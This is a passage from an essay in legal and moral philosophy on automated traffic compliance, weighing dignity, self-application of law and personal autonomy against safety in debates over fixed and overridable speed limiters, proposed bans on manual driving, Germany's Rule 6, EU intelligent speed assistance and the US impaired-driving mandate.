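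Green replies that a complicated concept should be clarified rather than banned, and that dignity has a practical role as a foundation of international human rights law. Both points seem right, but a concept that is useful in the preamble to a treaty may not help settle a dispute about cars. Canada's experience with dignity as a legal test is discouraging. In 1999 its Supreme Court made protecting dignity the central purpose of the constitutional ban on discrimination. In 2008 the court stopped using dignity as the test because it had found it confusing and an additional burden on people bringing equality claims.

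Macklin's critics can use her own method of deleting the word "dignity" and checking whether any meaning is lost. Stahl and colleagues try this on a statement that robots help older people to maintain "independence and dignity", and find that the benefit is still clear without "dignity". But in cases like Diallo's, they think the word adds something about how other people see a person and how this affects her self-respect. They conclude that AI ethics should treat dignity as one value among others, without automatic priority, though they put it first in extreme cases such as torture and slavery.

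### What dignity adds to a complaint about autonomy

The deletion test also applies to the cars. If a driver says that the fixed limiter offends her dignity because she can no longer choose her speed, her argument would be just as strong without the mention of dignity. Her complaint is about personal autonomy, and its strength depends on how much choosing her speed matters compared with other people's safety.

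Suppose a government required fixed speed limiters only in cars belonging to immigrants. An immigrant who has never broken the speed limit, and never wanted to, would find that the limiter hardly affects how she lives. She would still have a serious complaint, because the government has marked her out as less trustworthy than her neighbours, and autonomy alone does not seem to capture that complaint. Macklin could call this discrimination and avoid the word "dignity", but Macklin would then need to explain why discrimination is wrong even when it takes almost no choices away from the victim. The natural explanation is that it denies the victim equal standing, which is very close to what Waldron means by dignity.

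Dignity and autonomy also differ on consent. A driver who freely buys a car with a fixed limiter has little reason to complain about lost autonomy, whereas Kant and supporters of HD2b hold that some things are wrong even if people agree to them. This view probably doesn't help people who object to automated cars, since neither Kant nor those supporters give a reason why choosing a limiter would be wrong. Another drawback is that it lets others overrule a person's own view of what their dignity requires, as judges did with the German performers.

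HD1 adds a concern about the combined effect of such devices, which no individual driver could raise on her own behalf. Any one limiter, lock or ticket barrier removes a choice that few people miss and makes little difference to anyone's autonomy. But if a state managed most of life this way, children might grow up with little practice in choosing to do right. Brownsword acknowledges that nobody has identified how much management it would take for this to start happening. For now, the concern is a reason to monitor the overall use of such devices, but only a weak reason to object to any particular car.

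Dissent is perhaps the best candidate for something that people lose when a machine enforces a rule. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955, only a rule and the people who enforced it stood in her way. If the seats themselves had enforced segregation, she would have lost a way to show other citizens that the rule was unjust and to answer for her refusal in public, which is worth much more than a choice of seat. Brownsword considers the reply that people would still have enough opportunities for civil disobedience under more technological management, but he is not sure that it is right.

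Speed limits are an unpromising cause for civil disobedience, and a driver who thinks a limit is unjust can oppose it in other ways. It would be very different if a government had driverless cars programmed not to take anyone to a banned demonstration. The passengers would be just as safe on the road, but the government would be treating them as people whose objections it does not have to hear.

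## Applying rules to oneself and being made to comply

A speed-limit sign and a fixed limiter can both keep a car to 50 where the limit is 50. The sign works only if the driver reads it, sees that it applies to her and slows down, whereas the limiter works even if she isn't paying attention. Some legal philosophers believe that leaving people to apply the law to themselves is a way of respecting them. If they are right, a fixed limiter might wrong even a driver who never wanted to speed.

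### The self-application argument

Self-application means reading a rule, judging what it requires in the situation and acting accordingly. The idea comes from the American legal scholars Henry Hart and Albert Sacks. Waldron, in *Law, Dignity and Self-Control*, quotes their view that most law is "self-applying", including almost all of the law of contracts, property and crime. A driver who keeps to a speed limit of 50 has applied the rule correctly without any official having to act. Divorce is an exception. A husband cannot end his marriage by deciding for himself that he has met the legal conditions, because a court has to decide that.

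The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave this feature of law a moral meaning in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He argued that anyone who sets out to govern people by rules is committed to seeing them as responsible agents who can understand and follow those rules. Judging people by secret or retrospective laws, or ordering them to do the impossible, is therefore "an affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent". Waldron connects Fuller's point to Hart and Sacks. He thinks legal systems work by using people's ability to understand a rule and adjust their own behaviour, so ruling by law is very different from herding cows with a cattle prod or sheep with a dog.

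None of these writers was discussing speed limiters, but a critic of automated compliance can build an argument from their work:

1. Legal systems mostly leave people to apply rules to their own conduct.
2. Lawmakers who govern in this way treat people as responsible agents, capable of understanding and following rules.
3. Treating people as responsible agents respects their dignity, and disregarding that capacity is an affront to it.
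4. A machine that secures compliance, whatever the driver understands or wants, leaves her nothing to apply.
5. Lawmakers who replace self-application with such a machine disregard the driver's capacity to follow the rule.
6. Requiring the machine is therefore an affront to her dignity.

Automation is supposed to disrupt the practice described in premise 1. If every car had a fixed limiter, drivers would no longer apply speed limits to themselves, which is hard to deny. Premise 5 is much easier to deny, because people can remove an occasion for using a capacity without disregarding the capacity. For example, many employers deduct income tax before paying wages. Their staff have no chance to pay that tax honestly, but few of them see this as a judgment of their honesty.

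Fuller's examples do not quite support premise 5 either. In all of them, people cannot reliably follow the law, for instance because nobody has published it, whereas a limiter enforces a law that people cannot break. The person's decision makes no difference in either case, but in Fuller's cases she also faces punishment for something she could not avoid.

Waldron mentions one critic of premise 3, the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, who accepts that law guides people's actions but denies that this must express respect for their dignity. A gangster who tells shopkeepers to pay him by Friday also relies on them to understand and follow a rule, but he does not respect them. So self-application is not enough for respect, though respect might still require it.

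The argument allows exceptions even if every premise is roughly right. Waldron says law looks to voluntary compliance "wherever possible", which is weaker than saying it must always do so. Hart and Sacks noted that officials tend to apply the law case by case when accuracy matters a great deal, which drastically restricts private freedom and burdens public administration. A fixed limiter offers accuracy with hardly any officials, so the main remaining drawback is the loss of freedom.

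### From the sign to the driverless car

For a driver, self-application has four parts: reading the rule, judging what it requires in her situation, willing, and acting. Willing, the least obvious part, means bringing herself to do what the rule requires, perhaps even though she is late.

A traffic sign leaves all four parts to the driver, but how much judging she has to do depends on the rule. Waldron compares a law that requires drivers to go at a reasonable speed in fog with one that requires them to slow down by 15 mph when they can see less than a hundred metres. Under the first law, drivers have to work out the right speed themselves. Waldron thinks this gives ordinary people something of the dignity of judges, and he calls them "their own officials".

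A speed bump requires less of the driver than a posted limit does. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, takes this example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described engineers as delegating the enforcement of a speed limit to concrete. The driver does not have to read the limit, or even know there is one, as long as she sees the bump. She still judges, but perhaps what her suspension can take rather than what speed is safe near a playground. She still wills and acts, and can cross the bump at 50 if she accepts the damage to her car.

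With a fixed limiter, she no longer has that choice. Günther describes this as a move from preventing a breach to pre-empting it, because the driver does not have to react. She need not know the limit, and it doesn't matter whether she agrees with it or wants to exceed it. The limiter enforces only the precise rule, so she still has to decide how fast to go in fog, where the rule is vague and applying it takes much more judgement.

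| Design | Reading | Judging | Willing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Speed bump | Driver reads the road, not the rule | Driver, perhaps only about her car | Driver | Driver |
| Fixed limiter | Not needed | Driver, but only below the limit | Driver, but only below the limit | Driver works the pedals; the car caps the speed |
| Driverless car | No part left for the passenger | No part left | No part left | No part left |

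(A warning car leaves the driver the same parts as a sign does. An overridable limiter takes over much of the reading and judging, but she can still will to obey or to speed, because she can set it aside.)

The fixed limiter is a stranger case than the driverless car, even though the table might suggest that the driverless car is the most objectionable. With the limiter, the law still addresses the woman in the driver's seat, although she can no longer break it. A speed limit is not addressed to passengers, and nobody thinks that people on a train should be applying the railway signals to themselves. The concern with driverless cars is that if most people travelled in one, far fewer of them would practise applying traffic rules.

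### Impossibility structures and microdirectives

Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for controlling what people do through the design of products and places instead of through rules they may obey or break. Lucy, in *Law School 2061*, a review of two of Brownsword's books, quotes his full definition, which covers both preventing certain actions and removing people from an activity altogether. A fixed limiter is an example of the first, and a driverless car is an example of the second.

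Lucy illustrates the choice with the 2018 closure of Gatwick Airport after reports of drones nearby. The law already banned drones from the area. Pilots asked for larger exclusion zones and better policing, which would still have depended on drone owners obeying the law. Another proposal was software that stops drones from flying near airports. Lucy says rules look lax by comparison, because people can break them, and indirect, because they work through people's own reasoning about what to do. The self-application argument gives a reason to value that indirectness, even if it makes rules less effective.

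An "impossibility structure" is a design that makes breaking a rule practically impossible. Günther uses the term, citing Gless and Silverman (2023), who discuss smart cars, and Rich (2013), who asks whether governments should make crime impossible. A fixed speed limiter is an impossibility structure until someone works out how to disable it, but a speed bump is not, because drivers can still speed over it.

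It also matters who has to have the device. Many American states require people with a drink-driving conviction to fit a lock that stops them from driving when drunk. According to the essay *Ideal enforcement*, Congress has also told the national road-safety regulator to require new cars to detect impaired drivers. Under the self-application argument, the convicted driver has little to complain about, since she has already failed to apply the rule to herself. A sober driver with a clean record has more to complain about, because nobody waited to see whether she would obey. If dignity is instead a rank, the sober driver has less to complain about, because a device in every car singles nobody out.

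Technology can also change the rule itself. Casey and Niblett (2017), whom Günther quotes, describe a "microdirective", an instruction that software works out for one person in one situation. In their example, a woman who has been driving for twelve years gets a personal speed limit of 51.2 mph on a wet Tuesday afternoon. The legislature would set only a general goal, such as safe and smooth traffic. Software would calculate each limit from data about the driver, the road and the weather, and update it as conditions changed.

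A microdirective by itself replaces only the driver's judgment about how fast to go. A driver who sees a limit of 51.2 on her dashboard still has to slow down herself, and she can ignore it and drive at 60. If the car sends the limit straight to a fixed limiter, she no longer plays any part in complying.

One argument for personal limits is that a general rule treats a nervous beginner and an expert alike. Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021), whom Günther also discusses, compare such limits to personalised medicine. But people share a general rule. A driver who passes a 50 sign knows that the same limit applies to everyone else on the road, and if it seems absurd, she can find others who agree. If her own limit is 51.2, she cannot easily tell whether it is fair or a mistake. Günther expects solidarity to break down among citizens who cannot put themselves in one another's position. In Lucy's imagined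 history of the year 2061, protesters call a system of microdirectives "Feudalism 2.0", because feudal law also gave different people different rights and duties.

These objections do not apply to a fixed speed limiter that enforces the posted limit, because that limit is public and the same for everyone.

### Discretion, moral judgement and bad laws

Critics of perfect compliance make some claims that are true by definition and others that are predictions. As Günther reports, Mulligan (2008) argued that perfect enforcement eliminates discretion. This is true by definition, because people who cannot break a rule cannot make an exception to it. Whether losing discretion matters depends on how often an exception would be right, which is a question of fact.

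In the traffic examples in *Ideal enforcement*, a driver is clearly right to cross a double yellow line to avoid a fallen cyclist, and arguably right to cross it to give a cyclist more room. Driving above the limit to keep up with freeway traffic is harder to assess, because it may be safer at that moment but helps to make speeding normal. The law leaves room for such cases, since it has defences of necessity and police officers often use their discretion. The essay therefore distinguishes perfect enforcement, which is complete, from ideal enforcement, which is best for society.

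Most of the clear examples of good reasons to break a traffic rule involve steering across a line, which a speed limiter does not prevent. Good reasons for breaking a speed limit seem rarer, and an override could deal with many of them. The driver's loss of discretion is therefore a stronger objection to a machine that enforces every traffic rule than to one that enforces only the speed limit.

The best-known prediction is that people's moral judgement will weaken. Kerr (2010), writing about digital locks, warned of a "moral disability", and Shiffrin (2010) of "moral atrophy". Günther takes up both phrases, arguing that if machines follow the rules for people, people no longer need to deliberate and gradually lose the ability. Lucy suggests why this might happen. If being an agent is a skill like playing the piano, people need practice to be good at it, and frequent technological management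 leaves less room for practice.

Günther offers no data for this prediction. The comparison with the piano makes it plausible that people get worse at something they stop doing, but it does not show how far the decline would spread. A driver whose car has kept her to the limit for ten years may well be careless about speed in a hire car without a limiter. The claim that she will also be less honest or less considerate is much bigger, and would need evidence that people's judgement had declined in matters that no machine was handling for them. Trials that only measure driving speed could not provide that evidence. The effect could also be the opposite, if a driver who no longer watches the speedometer pays more attention to pedestrians.

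The other prediction, which Günther attributes to Mulligan, is that perfect enforcement would make it harder for a society to build the momentum to change unjust or unwise laws. People can't test a law by breaking it if they can't break it, but they have other ways to challenge it, so how much this slows reform is an empirical question. Ontario, for example, requires speed governors on trucks. The governors did not prevent a claim that the rule infringed drivers' fundamental freedoms, although *Ideal enforcement* notes that the claim failed.

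Speed limits do show how disobedience can provide information. According to the same essay, many limits in the United States are set so that 15% of drivers will exceed them. The essay says critics have good reason to attack this practice, which relies on seeing how fast people choose to drive. If every car had a fixed limiter, no measured speed would exceed the current limit, so the measurements could suggest that a limit was too high but never that it was too low.

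Günther worries most about the practice of holding one another responsible, which depends on the assumption that people can understand a rule and bring themselves to follow it. If machines secured compliance everywhere, he thinks, this practice could become superfluous, and citizens could also lose the habit of asking lawmakers for reasons. But he accepts that this is a matter of degree. He even asks why cars should not have a chip that slows them down automatically, and says it would be hard to object in public debate to the goal of preventing harm. He is therefore warning about how far a society should extend such devices, and his argument gives him little reason to reject a single fixed limiter.

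### Objections to the argument

An obvious objection is that locks and safes have not ended moral life. Brownsword replies that individuals' separate decisions to lock their doors differ from a concerted effort by the state. Most locks also resemble the speed bump more than the fixed limiter, because they make burglary harder but not impossible. The history of locks is good evidence that moral life can survive many obstacles to wrongdoing, but weaker evidence about a society in which many kinds of wrongdoing are impossible.

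Another objection is that people often comply out of habit or fear already. A driver who slows down only because she has seen a speed camera shows little virtue, so it is unclear what she would lose if a limiter slowed her down instead. This is a problem for anyone who, like Brownsword, values doing the right thing for the right reason. It is less of a problem for Waldron, because a frightened driver still reads the sign, works out what it requires and controls her own car. Waldron accepts that law is coercive and regards self-application as a respectful form of coercion, since even someone under threat applies the rule to herself.

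People who follow a rule out of habit are applying it to themselves more than it seems. Günther notes that people stop at red lights almost automatically, but adults first have to work hard to teach small children not to run across. An experienced driver who stops without thinking is using something she once learned, and she can start thinking again if an ambulance comes up behind her.

People may also choose to bind themselves. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he told them to tie him tighter if he begged to be released. Günther, following Jon Elster, treats this self-binding as a technique for dealing with a weak will. A driver who knows that she speeds when she is late could buy a fixed limiter for the same reason. She would be exercising her will in advance, as Odysseus did before he heard the song, and an override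 might defeat the purpose.

The comparison with Odysseus is a good answer for someone who chooses a speed limiter, but it does not cover a driver whose government requires one. Odysseus had only himself tied up, and only for part of a voyage. The comparison extends to a legal requirement only if citizens can be said to bind themselves through their legislature, which depends on how much control they have over the law.

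A stronger objection concerns the people whom speeding drivers hit. Günther describes a driver who passes a school at 30 mph in a 20 mph zone and hits a child who runs into the road. A limiter could have kept him slow enough to brake in time. The child had a claim to protection, and it would be grotesque to tell her parents that the driver needed an opportunity to show self-control. *Ideal enforcement* mentions a suggestion that perfect compliance with existing traffic rules could reduce deaths by just over half. That figure covers all traffic rules, not only speed limits, but it gives an idea of how much drivers' freedom to disobey may harm other people.

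Someone who accepts the self-application argument can reply that respect for drivers was never meant to be the only consideration. Waldron's phrase "wherever possible" allows a limiter if signs and fines keep failing. But the argument then shows only that there is a reason against the limiter, and saving a child's life is usually a better reason for it.

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016) goes further and argues that respect for law requires automation. He says the purpose of the rule of law is to have people live under principles that apply impartially, for everyone's benefit. Human officials are biased, weak-willed and easily tired, but people could design machines to be unbiased and tireless. The designers are fallible too, but they can take their time, and others can check their work. He concludes that societies should automate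 making, administering and enforcing law as far as they can.

MacIntosh writes about weapons and legal institutions, so his argument does not directly concern drivers' compliance. It does apply to traffic police, who may stop one speeding driver and let another go. But a speed camera that fined all speeding drivers equally would be impartial and still leave drivers to apply the limit themselves. Impartiality is therefore a reason to automate enforcement, which is different from making the rule impossible to break.

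MacIntosh also concedes that knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and that a robot which obeyed blindly would not fully understand law. He proposes building machines that can make moral judgements. A fixed limiter cannot make them, so the simplest way to allow for justified exceptions is to give the driver an override.

### Restricted and unrestricted moralists

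Much of this dispute is about whether people must be free to do wrong even when other people's lives depend on their doing right. Brownsword distinguishes two kinds of moralist on this question. Both accept that any moral community needs its members to be alive, reasonably safe, and able to pursue their own plans and develop their own moral judgement. Both also agree that everyone has a duty to protect these shared conditions.

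Unrestricted moralists want people to do right freely in everything. They have misgivings even about surveillance, because the fear of getting caught may crowd out the moral reason for obeying. They think a fixed speed limiter is worse, since the driver no longer has to ask what she ought to do. Restricted moralists think the demand to do right freely applies fully only to conduct that takes the shared conditions for granted, such as keeping a promise or helping a friend move house. For them, a design that makes it impossible to poison a reservoir need not remove anything of moral value.

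Brownsword leaves open whether unrestricted moralists have a good reason to prefer free choice where rules have failed and technology would work. The school street is a hard case for them. If they oppose a limiter there, they ask children to bear a risk so that drivers can choose well. If they accept it as the lesser evil, they agree with restricted moralists about what to do and disagree only about whether something valuable has been lost.

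The unrestricted view is more persuasive when a technology changes the person. Brownsword mentions *A Clockwork Orange*, Anthony Burgess's novel in which the state conditions a violent young man until he seems to have no choice but to behave well. A speed limiter changes only the car. The driver can still want to speed, or be glad that she can't, and she can still do wrong in many other ways.

The two views also support different kinds of override. A restricted moralist has a reason to allow an override for medical emergencies, because speed may then protect a life. The car could record each use, and the driver might have to justify it afterwards. An unrestricted moralist may want an override that drivers can use for any reason, so that keeping to the limit remains a choice. Brownsword considers a similar proposal for driverless cars and says it looks like "a hostage to fortune", though he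 thinks a community anxious to preserve moral choice might take it seriously.

Brownsword's other open question is how much moral choice the restricted view leaves. That depends on what counts as protecting the shared conditions, and speed limits are hard to classify. A limit outside a school protects lives, but governments can also set limits to reduce noise or keep traffic moving. The 51.2 mph limit serves both safety and smooth traffic, and the driver cannot tell how much each contributed to the number. A restricted moralist who accepts a fixed limiter outside the school has no similar reason to accept one on an empty road where the limit exists only to reduce noise.

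The same problem arises with other rules a car could enforce. *Ideal enforcement* points out that companies could use sensors inside a vehicle to detect people who take illegal drugs, have sex, make a mess or don't wear a seat belt. If a pedestrian got in the way of a driverless car, the company running it might be able to identify him and suspend his account on its shopping site. A restricted moralist could accept the speed limiter because it protects other people's lives and still object to almost all of these other measures.

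## What automation does to personal autonomy

A driver who accepts that a fixed speed limiter protects other people may still complain that it reduces her personal autonomy. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for judging whether a system such as a driverless taxi service is ethically acceptable. Under this method, developers should respect people's capacity to live and act on their own reasons, and check that any constraints on that capacity are distributed fairly among everyone affected. Fairness matters because the same car can reduce one person's autonomy while increasing another's.

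### Control over the driving, the journey and the car's values

People can control a car's operation, for instance by steering, braking and deciding when to overtake. They can also control its goal, meaning where it goes and when, and the values applied in driving it, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. In an ordinary car the driver controls all three at once, so there is rarely any reason to distinguish them.

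Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, make similar distinctions, using the traffic psychologist John Michon's division of driving into working the pedals and wheel, choosing manoeuvres, and planning the trip. They treat the first two as deciding for oneself how to drive, and trip planning as part of the freedom to pursue a good life. They think driving decisions have moral weight because people show care or recklessness in how they brake and overtake.

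A self-driving taxi gives a blind woman more control over her journeys, since she can get to a night shift or a friend's house without asking for a lift. She gives up no control over the driving, because the law never let her drive. Her sighted neighbour does give up that control if he switches to the same taxi, and he could already go where he liked. He mostly gains time to read or sleep on the way, and perhaps the option of living further from work.

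Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, concludes that engineers face conflicting requirements when they design cars to support personal autonomy. Keeping people in charge of driving decisions favours cars that share control with a driver, but helping people to pursue a good life favours cars that need no driver, since someone who cannot drive is usually poorly suited to supervising a car. A compromise based on partly automated cars would still exclude blind people who want to travel alone.

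The conflict is milder while both kinds of car are available, because her taxi does not stop anyone else from driving. It becomes serious if a government allows only one kind.

In this comparison, the fixed limiter is worse for the driver's autonomy than the driverless car, although it takes over much less of the driving. It removes a little of her control over how the car operates and does not enable any journey she could not already make. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, expect the public to regard a limiter as a restriction on what a car can do, and a driverless car as an improvement that frees people from a burden.

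The blind woman's gain depends on who runs the service. A taxi company can raise its fares or stop serving her district, and she cannot fall back on driving herself. Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that the technology will help disabled people much if manufacturers design it for wealthy, able-bodied buyers. They also point out that a passenger may want to avoid certain roads to protect her privacy, which is difficult if the car chooses the route.

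A personal right to set the car's values is harder to defend. A passenger can reasonably ask for gentler braking, because she is the one who feels sick. But if she wants the car to pass closer to cyclists so that she arrives sooner, the cyclists bear the risk. Santoni de Sio and Fossa discuss this problem for unavoidable crashes, where drivers' combined preferences might systematically disadvantage cyclists or elderly people. They suggest that a public body representing everyone should make the final decision.

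### Risks to oneself and risks to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, he wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant". This "harm principle" easily supports a speed limit outside a school, but makes it hard to justify a law that requires motorcyclists to wear helmets.

The legal scholar Michael Dorf writes in Justia Verdict (2016) that many risks people take with their own lives also affect others. A motorcyclist who dies without a helmet may leave orphans, whom the state may have to support. Dorf still finds the case for eventually banning human-driven cars much stronger than the case for requiring helmets, because a car can kill people who never chose the risk.

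A single safety device can protect both its user and other people. A fixed speed limiter mainly protects the driver on an empty mountain road, but mainly protects pedestrians in town. Someone who strictly applies Mill's harm principle could therefore support a limiter that works only where the car might hit other people, although a car cannot always detect whether anyone is nearby.

"Dignity of risk" is often the best argument against protecting people from themselves. Robert Perske introduced the idea in a 1972 article about people with intellectual disabilities, whose carers tried to remove every danger from their lives. He thought people develop by trying things and sometimes failing, and that overprotection denies them the chance. "There can be crippling indignity in safety," he wrote. He meant prudent risks, and did not want carers to let people walk into obvious disaster.

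Perske's argument works because the person who takes the risk is also the one who may learn from it or get hurt. If a young man with an intellectual disability travels across town alone and gets lost, his afternoon is spoiled, but he may find the way next time. Dignity of risk is a weak argument against speed limiters, because a pedestrian hit by a speeding driver gains nothing from the driver's freedom to make mistakes.

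Perske's reasoning is a better argument for letting disabled people use driverless cars. Suppose a care home forbids a resident to ride alone in a driverless taxi because the car might break down and frighten him. If he understands that risk and still wants to go, Perske's reasoning supports him. The taxi's danger to pedestrians is a separate matter, which regulators have to decide in the same way for all passengers.

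### The case for banning manual driving

Sparrow and Howard go well beyond limiters and argue that manual driving should eventually become illegal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to impose risks on others who have not consented.
2. The public resents risks from driving that are not necessary for transport and convenience, as its support for drink-driving laws shows.
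3. Once driverless cars are less dangerous to third parties than human drivers are, people can have transport and convenience without the extra risk of human driving.
4. Anyone who takes the wheel from then on imposes an unnecessary risk on others, which is unethical.
5. The law should therefore prohibit manual driving.

At that point, they say, a human driver will be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". They do not expect governments to take away everyone's old car, since owners keep their cars for about a decade. They think governments would more likely require new cars to have no manual option, or ban manual driving on public roads in cars that can drive themselves.

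Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that if a few reckless people cause most fatal crashes, a driverless car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Making a careful driver use it would put her at greater risk for other people's benefit. They reply that engineers would soon close the gap between the average driver and the best one, and that governments should in any case aim to save the most lives. The first reply is a prediction, and the second will not persuade anyone who thinks individuals have rights against such trade-offs.

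The second premise is also open to challenge. Sparrow and Howard admit that the law tolerates a good deal of unnecessary risk, since lower speed limits would save lives. They also list only a few of the goods of driving. Seidman and Gaon favour phasing in a ban, but in *A Future without Human Driving* (2020) they describe several other things that people value in driving. It can be a form of self-expression, and it is one of the few activities in which people of every age and class have to accommodate one another. A driverless car does not provide these goods, so a driver who values them has a reason to take the risk, though she would still have to show that they are worth the danger to others.

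Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, reach nearly the same conclusion as Sparrow and Howard. They imagine a future in which driverless cars are significantly safer than human drivers. They reject the defence that the risks of manual driving are too small to matter morally, using a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that people do not accept such risks without some form of compensation. They add that countries usually forbid driving that people see as unnecessarily risky. They conclude that manually driven cars should be banned from regular traffic, but propose a way to reconcile the ban with many people's love of driving.

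### The claimed right to drive

Ratoff (2022) uses the harm principle to argue that the state may not make driverless cars compulsory on public roads. He interprets "harm to others" as a violation of their rights, because otherwise the state could forbid a divorce on the grounds that it makes someone miserable. He therefore holds that the state may ban an activity only if it violates the rights of third parties, and he claims that someone who drives herself instead of using a driverless car violates nobody's rights.

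Most of the work goes into defending the second premise. Ratoff accepts that people have a right against unnecessary risks, but only significant ones. Someone who runs on the pavement when he could have used a treadmill might knock a pedestrian over, yet he wrongs nobody by going for a run. Ratoff then compares driving to work with driving for fun. Let *X* be the risk that a human driver imposes on others during a trip, and *Y* the smaller risk from a driverless car. Someone who goes for a pleasure drive instead of watching television adds a risk of about *X*, because television endangers nobody. Someone who drives to work instead of letting the car do it adds only

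*X* − *Y*

which is less than *X*. So if the pleasure drive does not violate anyone's rights, neither does driving to work.

People came to assume that driving is permissible when there was no safer way to drive, and that assumption may not survive once automation provides one. Few people would now say that a pleasure drive violates anyone's rights. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, philosophers so commonly assume driving is permissible that most would reject a theory of risk that forbade it rather than question the assumption.

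Ratoff emphasises how unlikely any one trip is to kill somebody. He puts the American road death rate in 2014 at one death per 1.08 million miles, but his own totals of 32,675 deaths and 3,026 billion miles give one death per 93 million miles. The correction helps his case because it makes a single drive look far safer.

The main disagreement is about whether a government may add up small risks when deciding what to forbid, and more accurate crash data cannot settle it. Those 32,675 people died on trips that were each very unlikely to kill anyone. Ratoff assesses one driver's choice, while a legislature makes a rule for all drivers at once. He would answer that rights limit what a government may do for the greater good, however large that good is. Sparrow and Howard could reply that the victims had rights too.

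Ratoff also has to explain why the state may ban speeding. He says speeding adds much more risk than manual driving, and gives the example of driving at 150 mph. Most speeding is much milder. By a common rule of thumb in road-safety research, fatal crashes increase with the fourth power of average speed, so driving at 33 mph where the limit is 30 would raise the risk of a death by about 46%. In the IIHS study, human drivers had roughly three times as many police-reportable crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. The two figures measure different kinds of crash, and the human average includes drunk drivers. Still, on these figures, manual driving could add more risk than the mild speeding that Ratoff thinks a state may punish.

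None of this would help a driver who objects to a fixed speed limiter. Ratoff accepts speed limits and defends only a right to drive, which the driver keeps even if the car cannot exceed the limit.

Ratoff allows that people may have a moral duty to use driverless cars even if the law should not enforce it. The North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* suggests that people have a duty to use a safety technology if it greatly reduces the risks they impose on others without consent and those risks include severe harm. There must also be no considerably better or fairer alternative, and the technology must not be an excessive burden. These conditions will be easier to meet for some people than for others. A man with failing eyesight, for example, has more reason to stop driving than his healthy daughter and more to gain from a car that drives him.

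### Germany's Rule 6

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), chaired by a former constitutional judge. In Rule 6 of its report, the commission says that introducing highly automated driving may be ethically required if it can reduce harm, but calls a legal duty to use fully automated transport "ethically questionable" if the duty means submitting to technological imperatives. It refers to a "prohibition on degrading the subject to a mere network element", which recalls the object formula in German constitutional law.

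Rule 6 is often easier to agree with than to apply, because it has no test for when a passenger becomes a mere network element. The commission seems to worry about drivers who can no longer bypass a system that controls all traffic centrally. Rail passengers already travel in such a system, and nobody thinks it degrades them, but they can choose to go by car instead. If every car became part of a similar system, someone in a village without a bus would have no other practical way to travel. The rule therefore makes most sense as an objection to leaving people without an alternative. A ban on manual driving in city centres, where people can walk or take a tram, would fit the rule much better than a ban everywhere.

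The Ethics Commission says that a general improvement in safety cannot on its own justify compulsory automation, though it does not rule out compulsion. It counts the enjoyment of driving among the things people would lose. It also says that autonomous people may make unreasonable choices, such as driving more aggressively or exceeding an advisory speed limit, and that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". This is a fair description of democratic politics, in which voters accept some danger for the sake of other things, but a weaker defence of aggressive driving, because other people have to share the road with the driver.

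The same problem affects the commission's view of machines that give orders. It accepts warnings to tired drivers but criticises a car that will not start until the driver has taken a break. It compares such a car to a care robot that forces a patient to take medication, and says that both the patient and the driver must keep the right to decide. But dignity of risk is a good argument for the patient and not for the driver. A patient who refuses her tablets usually endangers only herself, whereas a driver who falls asleep at 120 km/h may kill people in another car.

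### Two laws

European Union Regulation 2019/2144 requires "intelligent speed assistance", which detects the speed limit from road signs or a digital map and responds when the driver exceeds it. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers can use a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or automatic speed control. The driver must always be able to exceed the limit and to switch the system off, though it comes on again the next time the car starts.

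The regulation lets the driver override the system for a moment by pressing harder on the pedal, or turn it off for the whole trip. This limits her personal autonomy very little, since the law only makes her take a small step before she speeds. The drawback is that a driver who always wants to speed can take that step on every trip.

Field trials suggest that speed limiters that drivers can override change behaviour but help least with the drivers who most need them. In Lund, Sweden, Várhelyi and colleagues (2004) studied almost 300 vehicles with an accelerator pedal that resisted when the driver reached the speed limit, but could be overridden by pressing harder. Drivers used the system for six months to a year. They kept to speed limits considerably better with it, and their travel times stayed about the same.

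Lai and Carsten (2012) reported on British trials in which 79 drivers used cars with a speed limiter they could override. The drivers had a month without the limiter, four months with it and another month without it. The limiter reduced excessive speeding and made speeds vary less. But drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was perhaps most needed, and the people who overrode it most stood to gain the most in safety. These drivers had agreed to take part, so people who have a limiter only because the law requires it might override it even more.

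A fixed limiter would have stopped the drivers who most needed stopping, while an overridable one let many of them keep speeding. Most people kept to the limit voluntarily, which is encouraging for defenders of personal autonomy because a government can get part of the benefit without forcing anyone.

In the United States, Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to mandate technology in new passenger cars that prevents impaired driving. The technology must passively detect that a driver is impaired or over the legal alcohol limit, then prevent or limit the car's operation. The section does not give drivers a right to override the technology. NHTSA asked for public comments on possible approaches in January 2024 and missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule.

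Opponents in Congress call the technology a "kill switch". In 2025 Representative Scott Perry introduced a bill to repeal the section, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment by Thomas Massie that would have blocked government spending on it. The nickname is misleading if it suggests that the police could switch cars off remotely, because the section requires only a system inside the car. But opponents can still make the sober driver's complaint that nobody waited to see whether she would obey, and add that she cannot argue with the car.

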